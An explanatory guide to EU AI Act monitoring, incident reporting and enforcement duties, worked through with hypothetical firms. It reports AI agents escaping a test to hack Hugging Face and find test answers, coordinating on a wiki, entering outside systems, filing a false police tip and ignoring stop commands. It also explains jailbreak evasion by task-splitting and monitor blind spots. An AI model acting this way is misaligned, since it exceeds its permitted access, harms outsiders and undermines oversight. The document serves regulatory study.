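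Signatories of the Code must monitor each systemic-risk model to check whether its risks may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. They must also use their best efforts to gather information to forecast when their models will reach the next risk tier. Alder runs its own chatbot, so it must monitor the model as part of that product.

Measure 3.5 gives 11 examples of methods. Alder must take them into account but does not have to use them all. The main ones find different things:

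| Method | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated review of requests and answers | Known kinds of misuse, in any number of conversations | Coded language; a harmful task split into harmless pieces |
| Account investigation | Patterns across conversations or linked accounts | People who keep changing accounts |
| User reports | Harm that people notice | Harm whose victims do not know AI played a part |
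| Bug bounties (rewards for reporting weaknesses) | New jailbreaks | Jailbreaks whose finders prefer to use or sell them |
| Watching forums, code sites and malware | Shared jailbreaks and criminal tools built on the model | Private groups |
| Outside researchers | Weaknesses Alder did not look for | Actual misuse, since they do not see users' conversations |

A bounty for jailbreaks has to be large enough to cover the cost of finding one. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak in the best-defended models with its method would cost more than $14,000, so a $5,000 reward would be too small.

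People can also go to the regulator. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. If Alder ignored Birch's warnings about a fault in the model, Birch could use the reporting channel.

The Code suggests widening access gradually, based on monitoring results. Alder could start with 10,000 users and look for surprises before it admits millions.

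### Why most flags are false alarms

Suppose 100 of the 10 million daily conversations are malicious. Alder's automated monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

100 × 0.9 = 90 malicious conversations flagged

9,999,900 × 0.001 ≈ 10,000 harmless conversations flagged

Fewer than 1% of the conversations the monitor flags are malicious. The monitor is fairly accurate, but harmless conversations outnumber malicious ones by about 100,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. If Alder closed an account at every flag, it would punish users for about 111 harmless conversations for each malicious one.

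A second stage helps a great deal. Alder could have a slower, more expensive AI model read each flagged conversation together with the account's recent history. Suppose it passes on 90% of the real cases and 2% of the false alarms:

| Stage | Malicious | Harmless | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the first monitor | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
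| After the second stage | 81 | About 200 | 29% |

At 15 minutes per case, human investigators would need about 2,500 hours a day, or about 315 people, to read everything the first monitor flags. The second stage reduces this to about 70 hours, or nine people, but it misses nine more malicious conversations, bringing the total missed to 19.

The second stage helps this much only if it has information the first lacked, because two similar models reading the same text tend to make the same mistakes.

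Alder could instead make the first monitor more sensitive. If it caught 99% of malicious conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, the second stage would pass on 89 real cases and 2,000 false alarms. Alder would then need 65 investigators to catch eight more malicious conversations a day. That expense may be justified when the subject is biological weapons, but it is hard to justify for spam.

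Counting flags by account takes less work. Suppose every account holds ten conversations a day, all 100 malicious conversations come from ten accounts, and Alder investigates any account with at least two flags. It would almost certainly find all ten malicious accounts. If false alarms fell at random, it would also investigate about 45 of the million harmless accounts. The true number would be higher because false alarms in practice cluster on certain users, such as a nurse who asks about overdoses every day. A criminal can also defeat the method by using a new account for each conversation.

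These calculations assume that Alder knows how many malicious conversations it misses, which is hard to measure. The first monitor misses ten a day. If staff read 10,000 unflagged conversations at random, they would have about a 1% chance of finding any of them. A better check is to have staff pose as misusers and count how many of their conversations the monitor catches. Alder should keep the timing and wording of these tests secret from the team that runs the monitor.

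### Misuse that providers have reported

Some providers publish accounts of the misuse they find. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding agent to steal data and extort money, targeting at least 17 organisations, including some in healthcare and the emergency services. Anthropic closed the accounts, built a new classifier for this kind of activity and gave technical details to the authorities.

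That November, Anthropic reported a spying campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had used the same coding agent to try to break into about 30 targets and had succeeded with a small number. Anthropic had first noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, about two months before the public report. It spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign, closing accounts as it found them. It also notified the affected organisations.

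The attackers had split their work into small, innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was helping a security firm with defensive tests. This is hard to detect when each request is judged separately, but someone examining all of the account's activity could see that a network was under attack.

In both cases Anthropic found the misuse too late for some of the victims. Such reports are also a poor guide to how well monitoring works, because a company can describe only the misuse it caught. They would be more useful if they always gave the dates of the first misuse, the first flag and the account closure, so that readers could work out whether detection was getting faster.

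### Using real usage data in the risk assessment

At the July 2026 meeting where it discussed marginal-risk clauses, the AI Office explained to the Code's signatories how analysing real-world use can form part of monitoring under Measure 3.5. Maiziere (2026), in *Dispatch from Brussels*, a newsletter from the trade association techUK, reports the Office's view that such evidence complements rather than replaces tests before release. It can also inform several stages of the risk assessment. According to both this account and CADE's, usage analysis can support monitoring, so the Office does not appear to have created a new duty.

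Alder may find this data most valuable for its ransomware scenario, where the estimated harm depended heavily on the number of criminal groups. Alder had to guess that number before release, but afterwards it can count the separate groups that seek help with ransomware and correct for those it misses. If investigators confirm 81 malicious conversations a day and the system catches 81% of the ones staff plant, the true number of malicious conversations is about 100 a day. Real criminals are probably harder to catch than Alder's staff, so Alder should treat 100 as a minimum.

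A low count of detected misuse is weaker evidence than a high one, because criminals may have tried the model and switched to a competitor's, or they may have learned to avoid the monitor. Alder should not remove a safeguard just because its logs show little misuse, especially if the safeguard is the reason.

### Free access for outside researchers

Measure 3.5 requires Alder to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its model after release, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question. The evaluators must be able to test both the most capable version on the market and the version with the fewest safeguards, and to read any reasoning the model writes out. Outside tests before release also include the version with the fewest safeguards. Alder publishes its criteria for choosing evaluators and may give fewer of them access to that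 version. It can provide access online, on its own premises or on hardware it supplies.

Alder may use the results only to assess and reduce systemic risk. It must not retaliate against the evaluators, legally or technically, for testing the model or publishing what they find. Among other obligations, the evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, endanger the public or use their findings to make threats.

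For this protection to work, Alder should mark evaluators' accounts in advance and have a person review any closure. A researcher looking for jailbreaks behaves much like a criminal, so Alder's monitor may otherwise flag the account and close it automatically. The protection seems to cover only independent external evaluators, so a curious user who finds a jailbreak in the public chatbot may have to rely on Alder's general terms.

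Alder can delay publication for at most 30 business days (about six weeks) after it learns of the findings, even if it has not fixed the weakness by then. It may ask for longer only where that is exceptionally necessary, for instance because publication would materially increase the systemic risk. A company could argue this about almost any jailbreak that helps with biological weapons. A fair solution would be to publish on time that the weakness exists and how serious it is, but withhold the working prompts until Alder has fixed it.

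### Article 72 and the hiring tool

Under Article 72, Birch must check throughout its tool's life that the tool still meets the requirements for high-risk systems. It therefore has to use data from employers and other sources to watch for falling accuracy and growing bias as well as misuse. According to the text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX*, monitoring includes interaction with other AI systems "where relevant". Many applicants now write their CVs with chatbots, so Birch should check whether the tool favours the chatbots' style over that of equally qualified applicants who write their own CVs.

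Suppose employers normally overrule the tool in 5% of cases, and Birch receives data on 1,000 decisions a month. The standard error is:

√(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0069, or 0.69 percentage points

Chance alone would rarely push the monthly override rate above about 6.4%. If employers overrule the tool 80 times in one month, or 8%, Birch should find out why. It must not take a low rate as proof that there is no problem, because employers rarely look at the applicants the tool ranks last. Birch could ask them to review a small random sample of those applicants each month.

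Law-enforcement users do not have to share sensitive operational data. This protects investigations, but it means the maker of a face-recognition system may learn little about how the police use it.

Birch needs a written monitoring plan in its technical file. Under the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Commission is due to publish guidance and a voluntary template for this plan by 2 September 2027. These replace a mandatory template that was due by February 2026, a date some online copies of Article 72 still give. The new deadline is only three months before the high-risk rules apply to Birch, so it should draft its plan earlier and adjust it when the template appears.

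Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* lists the monitoring duties as in force since 2 August 2026, but the requirements that Birch's monitoring has to check do not apply yet.

### Privacy and logging

Alder's logs contain people's medical worries, love letters and business plans. The Omnibus states that EU law on personal data, privacy and confidential communications applies to personal data that companies process in connection with their duties under the AI Act. Alder therefore needs a legal basis for what it keeps and must delete what it no longer needs, so it cannot treat Measure 3.5 as permission to store every conversation.

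Most flags are false, so even if Alder keeps only flagged conversations and deletes them after 90 days, it will hold about 900,000 harmless ones at any time, many on sensitive subjects. If it deletes each one as soon as the second stage clears it, the number falls to about 18,000. The second stage therefore protects privacy as well as saving investigators' time.

Deleting conversations makes past misuse harder to detect. If Alder has deleted February's conversations, it cannot search them for a jailbreak that becomes public in March. A reasonable compromise would be to keep all conversations for a short period, such as two weeks, under strict access controls, and keep only confirmed or unresolved cases for longer. China's Interim Measures place more weight on misuse, requiring a provider that discovers illegal use to act against the user, keep records and report to the authorities.

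### Customers who want nothing kept

Some business customers insist that Alder store none of their data. Birch might insist on this too, because every request it sends contains somebody's CV. Measure 3.5 doesn't exempt such customers, but it requires only "appropriate" monitoring, which leaves room for methods that don't require storing data.

Alder can run its monitor while the model answers, block harmful requests and then discard the text. It could keep only the time, the customer and the type of each flag. This would reveal a customer with an unusual number of flags, but investigators could not read the conversations. This approach would also miss the method used in the spying campaign, where only the combination of requests was suspicious.

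Alder should therefore base each customer's privacy terms on how dangerous the model's help could be. Birch needs the model to compare CVs, so Alder can agree to store nothing and switch off advanced hacking help on Birch's account. A customer that wants both hacking help and no storage should have to run its own monitoring, keep its own logs and report misuse to Alder.

### Models that anyone can download

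If Alder published its model's parameters, people could run the model on their own computers. Alder could not see their requests or the model's answers, close their accounts, or install a better filter on their copies. Monitoring requirements for systemic-risk models still apply when the parameters are public, so Alder would have to rely on indirect evidence of misuse.

The provider of an open-weight model could watch code-sharing sites for copies altered to stop refusing harmful requests, test the most popular ones and track how often people download them. It could also study malware that contains or calls the model, and ask companies that host the model to report misuse. These methods can show that a dangerous version is circulating. They reveal much less about who uses it or how often, because one download can serve one hobbyist or a whole criminal group.

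The new EU ban on systems that produce child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images takes the same difference into account. A recital of the Omnibus suggests that providers who keep control of a system, for example by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse. Under the recital, when someone gets around the safeguards, providers should take corrective measures that are reasonable for how they released the system, for example as open source. The maker of a downloadable image model might publish a safer version and warn the companies that host the old one.

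A provider that plans to publish a model's parameters should first offer the model only through its own service for several months. The Code lists this kind of delay among its examples of safeguards. The provider would learn which harmful uses people attempt while it can still respond to them. It would not learn what people could do with the model's refusals removed, so the delay does not replace testing with fine-tuning attacks.

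## Correcting faults and reporting serious incidents

When a model or system causes harm, its provider often has to tell the authorities before it knows what went wrong. The work usually goes in this order:

1. Contain the harm, for example by switching off a feature, and save the logs and the exact version involved.
2. Decide whether the incident is reportable, and to whom.
3. Send a first report, even if it is incomplete.
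4. Find the cause.
5. Correct the fault.
6. Retest the corrected version, including for new faults.
7. Update the risk assessment.
8. Close the case and keep the records.

A hurried repair can destroy evidence of what caused a fault. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, a provider investigating a serious incident involving a high-risk system must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Birch can still act immediately by moving customers to an earlier version of its hiring tool and keeping the faulty version and its logs unchanged.

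### Corrective action

Article 20 applies as soon as the provider of a high-risk system has reason to think that the system breaks the Act's requirements, even if it has not yet harmed anyone. Suppose that in February 2028 employers overrule Birch's tool unusually often, and Birch finds that an update to Alder's model has lowered the scores of applicants with career breaks. Birch must immediately take whichever of these actions fits the fault:

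- repair the tool, here by returning to the earlier version of Alder's model
- withdraw it, which stops further sales but leaves existing customers with the tool
- disable it, so that recruiters read the CVs themselves
- recall it, which means getting copies back from customers or taking them out of use

Birch runs the tool on its own servers, so it can switch every customer to the earlier version within hours. A company whose software runs inside a customer's machines may be unable to do this quickly and may need a recall.

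Birch must also inform its distributors and the employers that use the tool. If the fault endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, Birch must investigate the cause and inform the national authority.

The repair does not help people whom the faulty version has already rejected. Suppose Birch rescores the 12,000 applications from the three affected weeks and finds 300 that should have been on a shortlist. Employers could still interview many of those applicants. Article 20 concerns the system's compliance and does not clearly require Birch to rescore past applications, but a reviewer should ask whether it did.

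Article 20 does not apply to Alder's general-purpose model, but a serious incident can require Alder to update its Model Report under Measure 7.6 of the Code. A near miss, which could have become a serious incident but did not, can also trigger an update, as can an incident involving another company's similar model. When a competitor publishes an account of a failure, Alder should check whether its own model could fail in the same way. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" for the new assessment and sets no fixed deadline.

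### What counts as a serious incident

The Act's definition, which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, covers incidents that directly or indirectly lead to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper reports that industry has broadly criticized the definition because many of its terms are vague or undefined. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* offers examples and a form for high-risk systems. Models with systemic risk have a separate template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

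The same fault may have to be reported under both sets of EU rules. If the lower scores for career breaks amount to unlawful discrimination against women, Birch may have to report this to the German authority under Article 73, and Alder may have to report it to the AI Office because its model contributed to it.

The Code counts serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but the Act's definition does not include them. These breaches include cyberattacks and the theft of a model's parameters, whether by a person or by the model itself. The difference matters for non-signatories such as Meta. Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, point out that the Commission's non-binding guidelines also treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents.

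California's SB 53 uses a narrower term, "critical safety incident". It covers four situations:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

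New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use essentially the same definition, according to Fischer and Presta. A break-in that only exposes data would usually fall outside all three laws.

### Deadlines for the first report

| Rules | First report due | Clock starts when the company |
|---|---|---|
| The Code | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | learns of its model's involvement |
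| AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | learns of the incident |
| California, SB 53 | 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury; otherwise 15 days | discovers the incident |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | 72 hours | learns of the incident |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | 72 hours | learns of the incident |

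The reporting deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. The guide *EU AI Act serious incident reporting* explains that a provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the incident, so a provider that establishes the link on day 3 cannot wait until day 15.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts later, when the company learns of its model's involvement or suspects it with reasonable likelihood. A company that examines its logs slowly therefore gets more time to report. A reviewer should ask when an employee first saw evidence of a link and compare that date with the one in the report.

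The first report under the Code must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence linking it to the incident. It must also describe the company's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. Alder can report the cause later, but it has to record what it does not yet know. Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that Article 73 also allows an incomplete first report.

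After one of OpenAI's agents breached the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the company waited a month before telling the government, and then wrote to a general public inbox. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI apologised and admitted it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

After the first report, Code signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must explain the cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed. An incident counts as resolved only when the signatory has repaired the harm, where possible, and assessed and reduced the related systemic risks.

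### One incident under every set of rules

Suppose it is 2028 and Alder has trained a successor model with 2 × 10^26 operations, which brings it under the Californian and New York laws. Alder also sells a control system for water plants that is built on this model. The system is high-risk because it is a safety component in critical infrastructure.

At a plant in Spain, the system does not respond to an operator's command to stop and adds too much chlorine to the water. Staff shut it down by hand, and the plant reopens the next day without lasting damage.

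| Date | Event or deadline |
|---|---|
| 1 March | The system ignores the command; 12 people fall ill |
| 2 March | One of them dies, and the water company tells Alder |
| 5 March | Alder's logs show that its model ignored the command |
| 6 March | California's 24-hour limit, because plants there run the same version |
| 8 March | New York's 72-hour limit |
| 12 March | Outer limit under Article 73 for a death |
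| 15 March | First report under the Code |
| 20 March | California's 15-day limit |
| 12 April | First update under the Code, if Alder reported on 15 March |
| 3 May | Alder resolves the incident |
| 2 July | Final report under the Code |

If Alder used all the time available, New York would hear about the death a week before the AI Office did. That would be hard to defend, because Article 55 requires a report "without undue delay", whatever the Code's outer limits are. The Spanish authority should also hear on 5 March, when Alder finds the likely link. Alder should write one factual account that day and send a version of it to everyone.

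The definitions can shorten these deadlines. If the chlorine had permanently wrecked the plant, the incident could count as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The Article 73 deadline would then be 4 March, a day before Alder found the evidence in its logs, so Alder would have to report based on suspicion.

Alder finds that an update had taught the model to treat some stop commands as errors to work around. It retrains the model and tests 3,000 stop commands without a failure. By the earlier calculation, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%, which is too high for a water plant. Alder therefore adds and tests a switch that cuts the system off without going through the model. It then reassesses the risk of losing control of the model in its other products.

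If the incident had happened at Birch, far fewer recipients would need a report. A biased ranking could be reportable within 15 days under both EU regimes, but neither California nor New York would require a report.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of an internal cybersecurity test and into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other, which did most of it, was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. They were trying to find the answers to the test. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI gave these dates:

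| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team notices an agent exchanging messages with other agents and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, staff trace unusual activity to a cybersecurity test but advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff take a compromised internal server offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
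| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds the likely link, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |

The Commission confirmed on 23 July that it had received a notification, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia. UE reaguje na incydenty z AI* reported that an EU official later said OpenAI had informed the Commission before it told the public. If so, the notification came within about a day of OpenAI finding the link, well inside the Code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches.

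Two weeks passed between the 27 June alert and the break-in, and OpenAI took another week to connect the break-in with its own models. It acknowledged that some of the early signs could have triggered a response sooner. The leaders responsible for incident response had not understood how significant the agents' messages were, although other staff had seen them.

Most of the changes OpenAI announced to its incident response are meant to get such signs to the right people. The company is setting severity levels that determine which behaviour staff must escalate. It is also specifying which teams take part and who may pause a test, isolate systems or approve a restart. OpenAI now aims for its monitors to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding worrying activity. If the on-call teams cannot prove within another 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

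This last rule reverses the decision of 27 June, when the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the company already knew what to look for when it made the calculation.

### Did OpenAI have to report?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this exemption probably puts the incident outside the reporting rules. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI did have to report it, but that the duty may not cover future incidents. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reports a Commission official's view that the Act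 can apply when a model escapes a test and affects the EU market.

The official's interpretation fits the purpose of the exemption better. Lawmakers can exempt a contained experiment because it affects nobody outside the laboratory, but that reason no longer applies once the model attacks another company.

Even then, the harm has to fit the definition of a serious incident. Fischer and Presta note that the break-in arguably does not, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. OpenAI has a clearer reason to report under the Code, which it has signed and which names cyberattacks, than under the Act.

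OpenAI did not formally report every incident. Independent researchers found that its agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The Commission confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed no formal report about this, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had tried to exploit security flaws.

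In another case, agents used a German wiki for software developers as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) reported that researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged it had not told the public.

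Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported the wiki case to the Commission. Euractiv writes that it did not. ABC Color quotes a spokesman who, when asked about the wiki, confirmed an incident report from OpenAI, but he may have meant the report on Hugging Face.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI reads the duty narrowly. This reading may be lawful, since neither episode clearly caused a harm listed in the Act. This reading also left the AI Office relying on outsiders to learn about behaviour that had begun two months before the Hugging Face break-in.

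### Anthropic's late discoveries

OpenAI's announcement seems to have helped Anthropic find incidents of its own. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic began reviewing records of its cybersecurity tests. It searched more than 140,000 test runs, according to Hardwareluxx, and found three cases in which its models had gained access to other organisations' systems. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic could not have met any reporting deadline for that case because the company did not know about it for about three months.

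In October, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models on real websites, including some run by government agencies. In one case, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police site, the model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The site's filter marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026).

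The model sent the tip on 18 July. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reported that Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police, a total of 81 days.

A stricter reporting deadline could have shortened only those nine days. To shorten the other 72 days, Anthropic would have had to check what its model submitted while the test was running. After the discovery, the company ended the automated test and added a validation step for future tests. It also said it was changing the model's training, because most incidents in the report involved a model working around a restriction instead of stopping.

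The tip probably did not meet the EU or Californian definitions, since it injured nobody and disrupted nothing important. But if the spam filter had been weaker, detectives could have spent days on the tip or questioned an innocent person.

### Near misses

No rule in the table requires a company to report a near miss by itself. Under the Code, Alder must include patterns of near misses in a report only when it can reasonably assume they are connected with a serious incident. The AI Office would therefore have received OpenAI's warnings from May to early July only after the break-in, though they might have helped to prevent it.

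Companies would probably object to reporting every near miss, and the AI Office could not read them all. If Alder's agents attempt a forbidden action once in 100,000 tasks and carry out 10 million tasks a day, Alder would have to report 100 attempts a day. A monthly count by type, with a full account of any new type, would be far easier to use. If attempts to get around a restriction rose from 100 a day to 400 after an update, the Office could ask why before anything serious happened.

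*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that proposals for reporting systems differ partly because they have different aims. A system meant to hold companies responsible needs names and evidence, while one meant to help companies learn needs many reports about small failures. A company will send more of those reports if it does not expect to be punished for each one. The near-miss counts should therefore go to staff who do not decide on fines.

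### Harm with many causes

Incident reports work best for events with a specific date and an identifiable victim. Suppose 100 hospitals use a tool built on Alder's model to decide which patients to see first, and each normally has 50 deaths a year among those patients. A fault raises the number to 55. Chance alone often moves a figure of 50 up or down by seven, so no single hospital would notice. Across all 100, deaths would rise from 5,000 to 5,500, far more than the 70 or so that chance would explain.

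Nobody could say which 500 patients died because of the tool, and each hospital might honestly conclude that it had no serious incident. The Act's phrase "directly or indirectly" is broad enough to cover such deaths, but somebody has to combine the hospitals' figures to detect them. The tool's provider is best placed to combine them, because it can collect data from every hospital.

Misuse creates a different problem because the Code gives no test for where indirect involvement ends. If criminals use Alder's model to write the code that shuts down a hospital's computers, and a patient dies after an ambulance is diverted, the model plausibly contributed to the death. If they use it only to translate the ransom note, the link is much weaker. Alder could ask whether the attack would probably have gone the same way without the model, and report when it is unsure.

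### Fear of admitting fault

A company's lawyers may prefer not to report an incident until they know who is to blame. Under the Code's recitals, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and the AI Office must keep the information confidential as the Act requires. But neither provision stops the Office from investigating the incident or victims from suing once they learn the facts.

Alder can reduce the risk by separating facts from judgements. The authorities need facts such as "the system ignored a stop command at 14:05", but a conclusion such as "we tested the update inadequately" can wait for the investigation. The final report has to explain the cause, so Alder should still include the inadequate tests there.

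The AI Office could announce that it will not hold an early report against a company merely because the first account turns out to be wrong or the incident turns out not to be reportable. Companies would then have less reason to wait for certainty before reporting, as OpenAI did in Australia.

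## How regulators check and enforce

Alder's Model Reports and incident reports give the AI Office only Alder's own account. To verify it, the Office can demand the underlying records and test the model itself. The Commission can also order changes and impose fines.

According to Mondaq, the Office also supervises AI systems made by the same company as the underlying model. It therefore supervises Alder's chatbot and model, while the German authorities will supervise Birch's hiring tool.

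### The Commission's powers

| Step | What the provider faces | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Structured dialogue | Talks with the AI Office | None; the Office may skip it |
| Request for information (Article 91) | Must supply documents and answers | The Commission needs them to assess compliance |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Must give access to the model | The information is insufficient, or the Office is investigating a systemic risk |
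| Measures (Article 93) | Must correct its documentation, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Pays up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The provider acted intentionally or negligently |

Under Article 91, a request from the European Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines for a wrong answer. Alder's lawyers may send the reply, but Alder remains responsible for any errors.

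If the answers are not enough, the Office can test the model under *Article 92*, after consulting the board of national representatives. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules. The European Commission can ask for as much access as Alder's own employees have, including the model's parameters and the computers that run it. It can also make Alder switch off logging, so that Alder cannot learn which tests the Office uses. Alder may object that an outside expert the Commission appoints is not independent, but it cannot veto the appointment.

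Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can order Alder to correct its documentation without testing anything. It can order new safeguards only after one of these evaluations raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The article doesn't set this condition for withdrawing a model, even though withdrawal is harsher, but a court would probably expect strong evidence for that too.

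Alder can avoid an order by offering commitments during the dialogue, such as limiting advanced hacking help to customers it has checked. The Commission can make the commitments binding and close the matter, then reopen it if Alder breaks them.

If the Commission finds an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. This is the closest the EU comes to stopping a release in advance.

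### Working out a fine

For a company with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is:

0.03 × €20 billion = €600 million

The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a company that earns €20 million a year. Alder, with revenue of $800 million, faces a maximum of $24 million.

These are maximum fines. According to the European Commission's *Article 101*, the amount depends on how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the Commission must take account of commitments made in the Code. Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to respond, in no more than 50 pages plus evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

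The maximum fine for giving the Office a misleading answer is the same as for breaching the safety duties. A company that hides a bad test result to avoid one fine therefore risks a second that could be just as large.

### The first requests

The Commission first used these powers in late August 2026, when it requested information from AI companies. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported them on 26 August, which is consistent with that date. Mondaq gives 29 August, which may come from a LinkedIn post by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, that The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) dates to that weekend.

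Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety, and about 20 companies received requests about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Some reports say that more than 30 companies received the copyright questions alone, but Virkkunen's figures suggest that roughly 30 is the total for both kinds of request. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among the recipients.

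The safety questions covered how companies protect their models from theft by people or AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor use after release. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports these topics from an interview with Virkkunen. Not every provider received a request, because the Commission had already been in close contact with some of them.

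The requests were titled "Simple request for information", which caused some confusion about whether companies had to reply. For models, Article 91 states that the provider "shall supply the information requested". "Simple request" is also a term in Article 75a, which the Omnibus added to the Act, but that article concerns AI systems, such as Alder's chatbot. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 75a AI Act Supervisory and enforcement powers of the AI Office* states that nobody has to answer a simple request under that article, although anyone who does must answer truthfully.

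According to Euractiv, a company that does not answer a request would receive a second one before any fine. Article 101 does not require a second request, so a company that waits for one could be fined.

### The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

On 6 November the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the incidents in which their agents escaped from tests. Virkkunen announced this in Lisbon, ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reported. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

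Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that companies themselves sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A request for information cannot solve that problem, because even a truthful reply will omit any incident the company has never found in its logs.

The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies. A request for information does not open formal proceedings, although some news outlets had been calling the matter an investigation since October.

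Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. This may be a stronger case than one about late reporting, because Article 55 covers risks that arise while a company develops a model. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the dispute over the research exemption applies here too. The companies could also argue that the break-ins happened before 2 August, when the Commission gained the power to fine. But the duties already applied by then, so the Court may eventually have to decide.

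The Commission does not appear to have used its power to designate a model below the compute threshold.

### How to answer a request

Suppose the Office sends Alder five questions. From earlier steps, Alder should already have the records it needs, but each answer could still go wrong.

| Question | Records needed | How the answer could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| How good is the model at hacking? | Every test run, with the model version | Alder reports its own 38 out of 100 but not the outside team's 44 |
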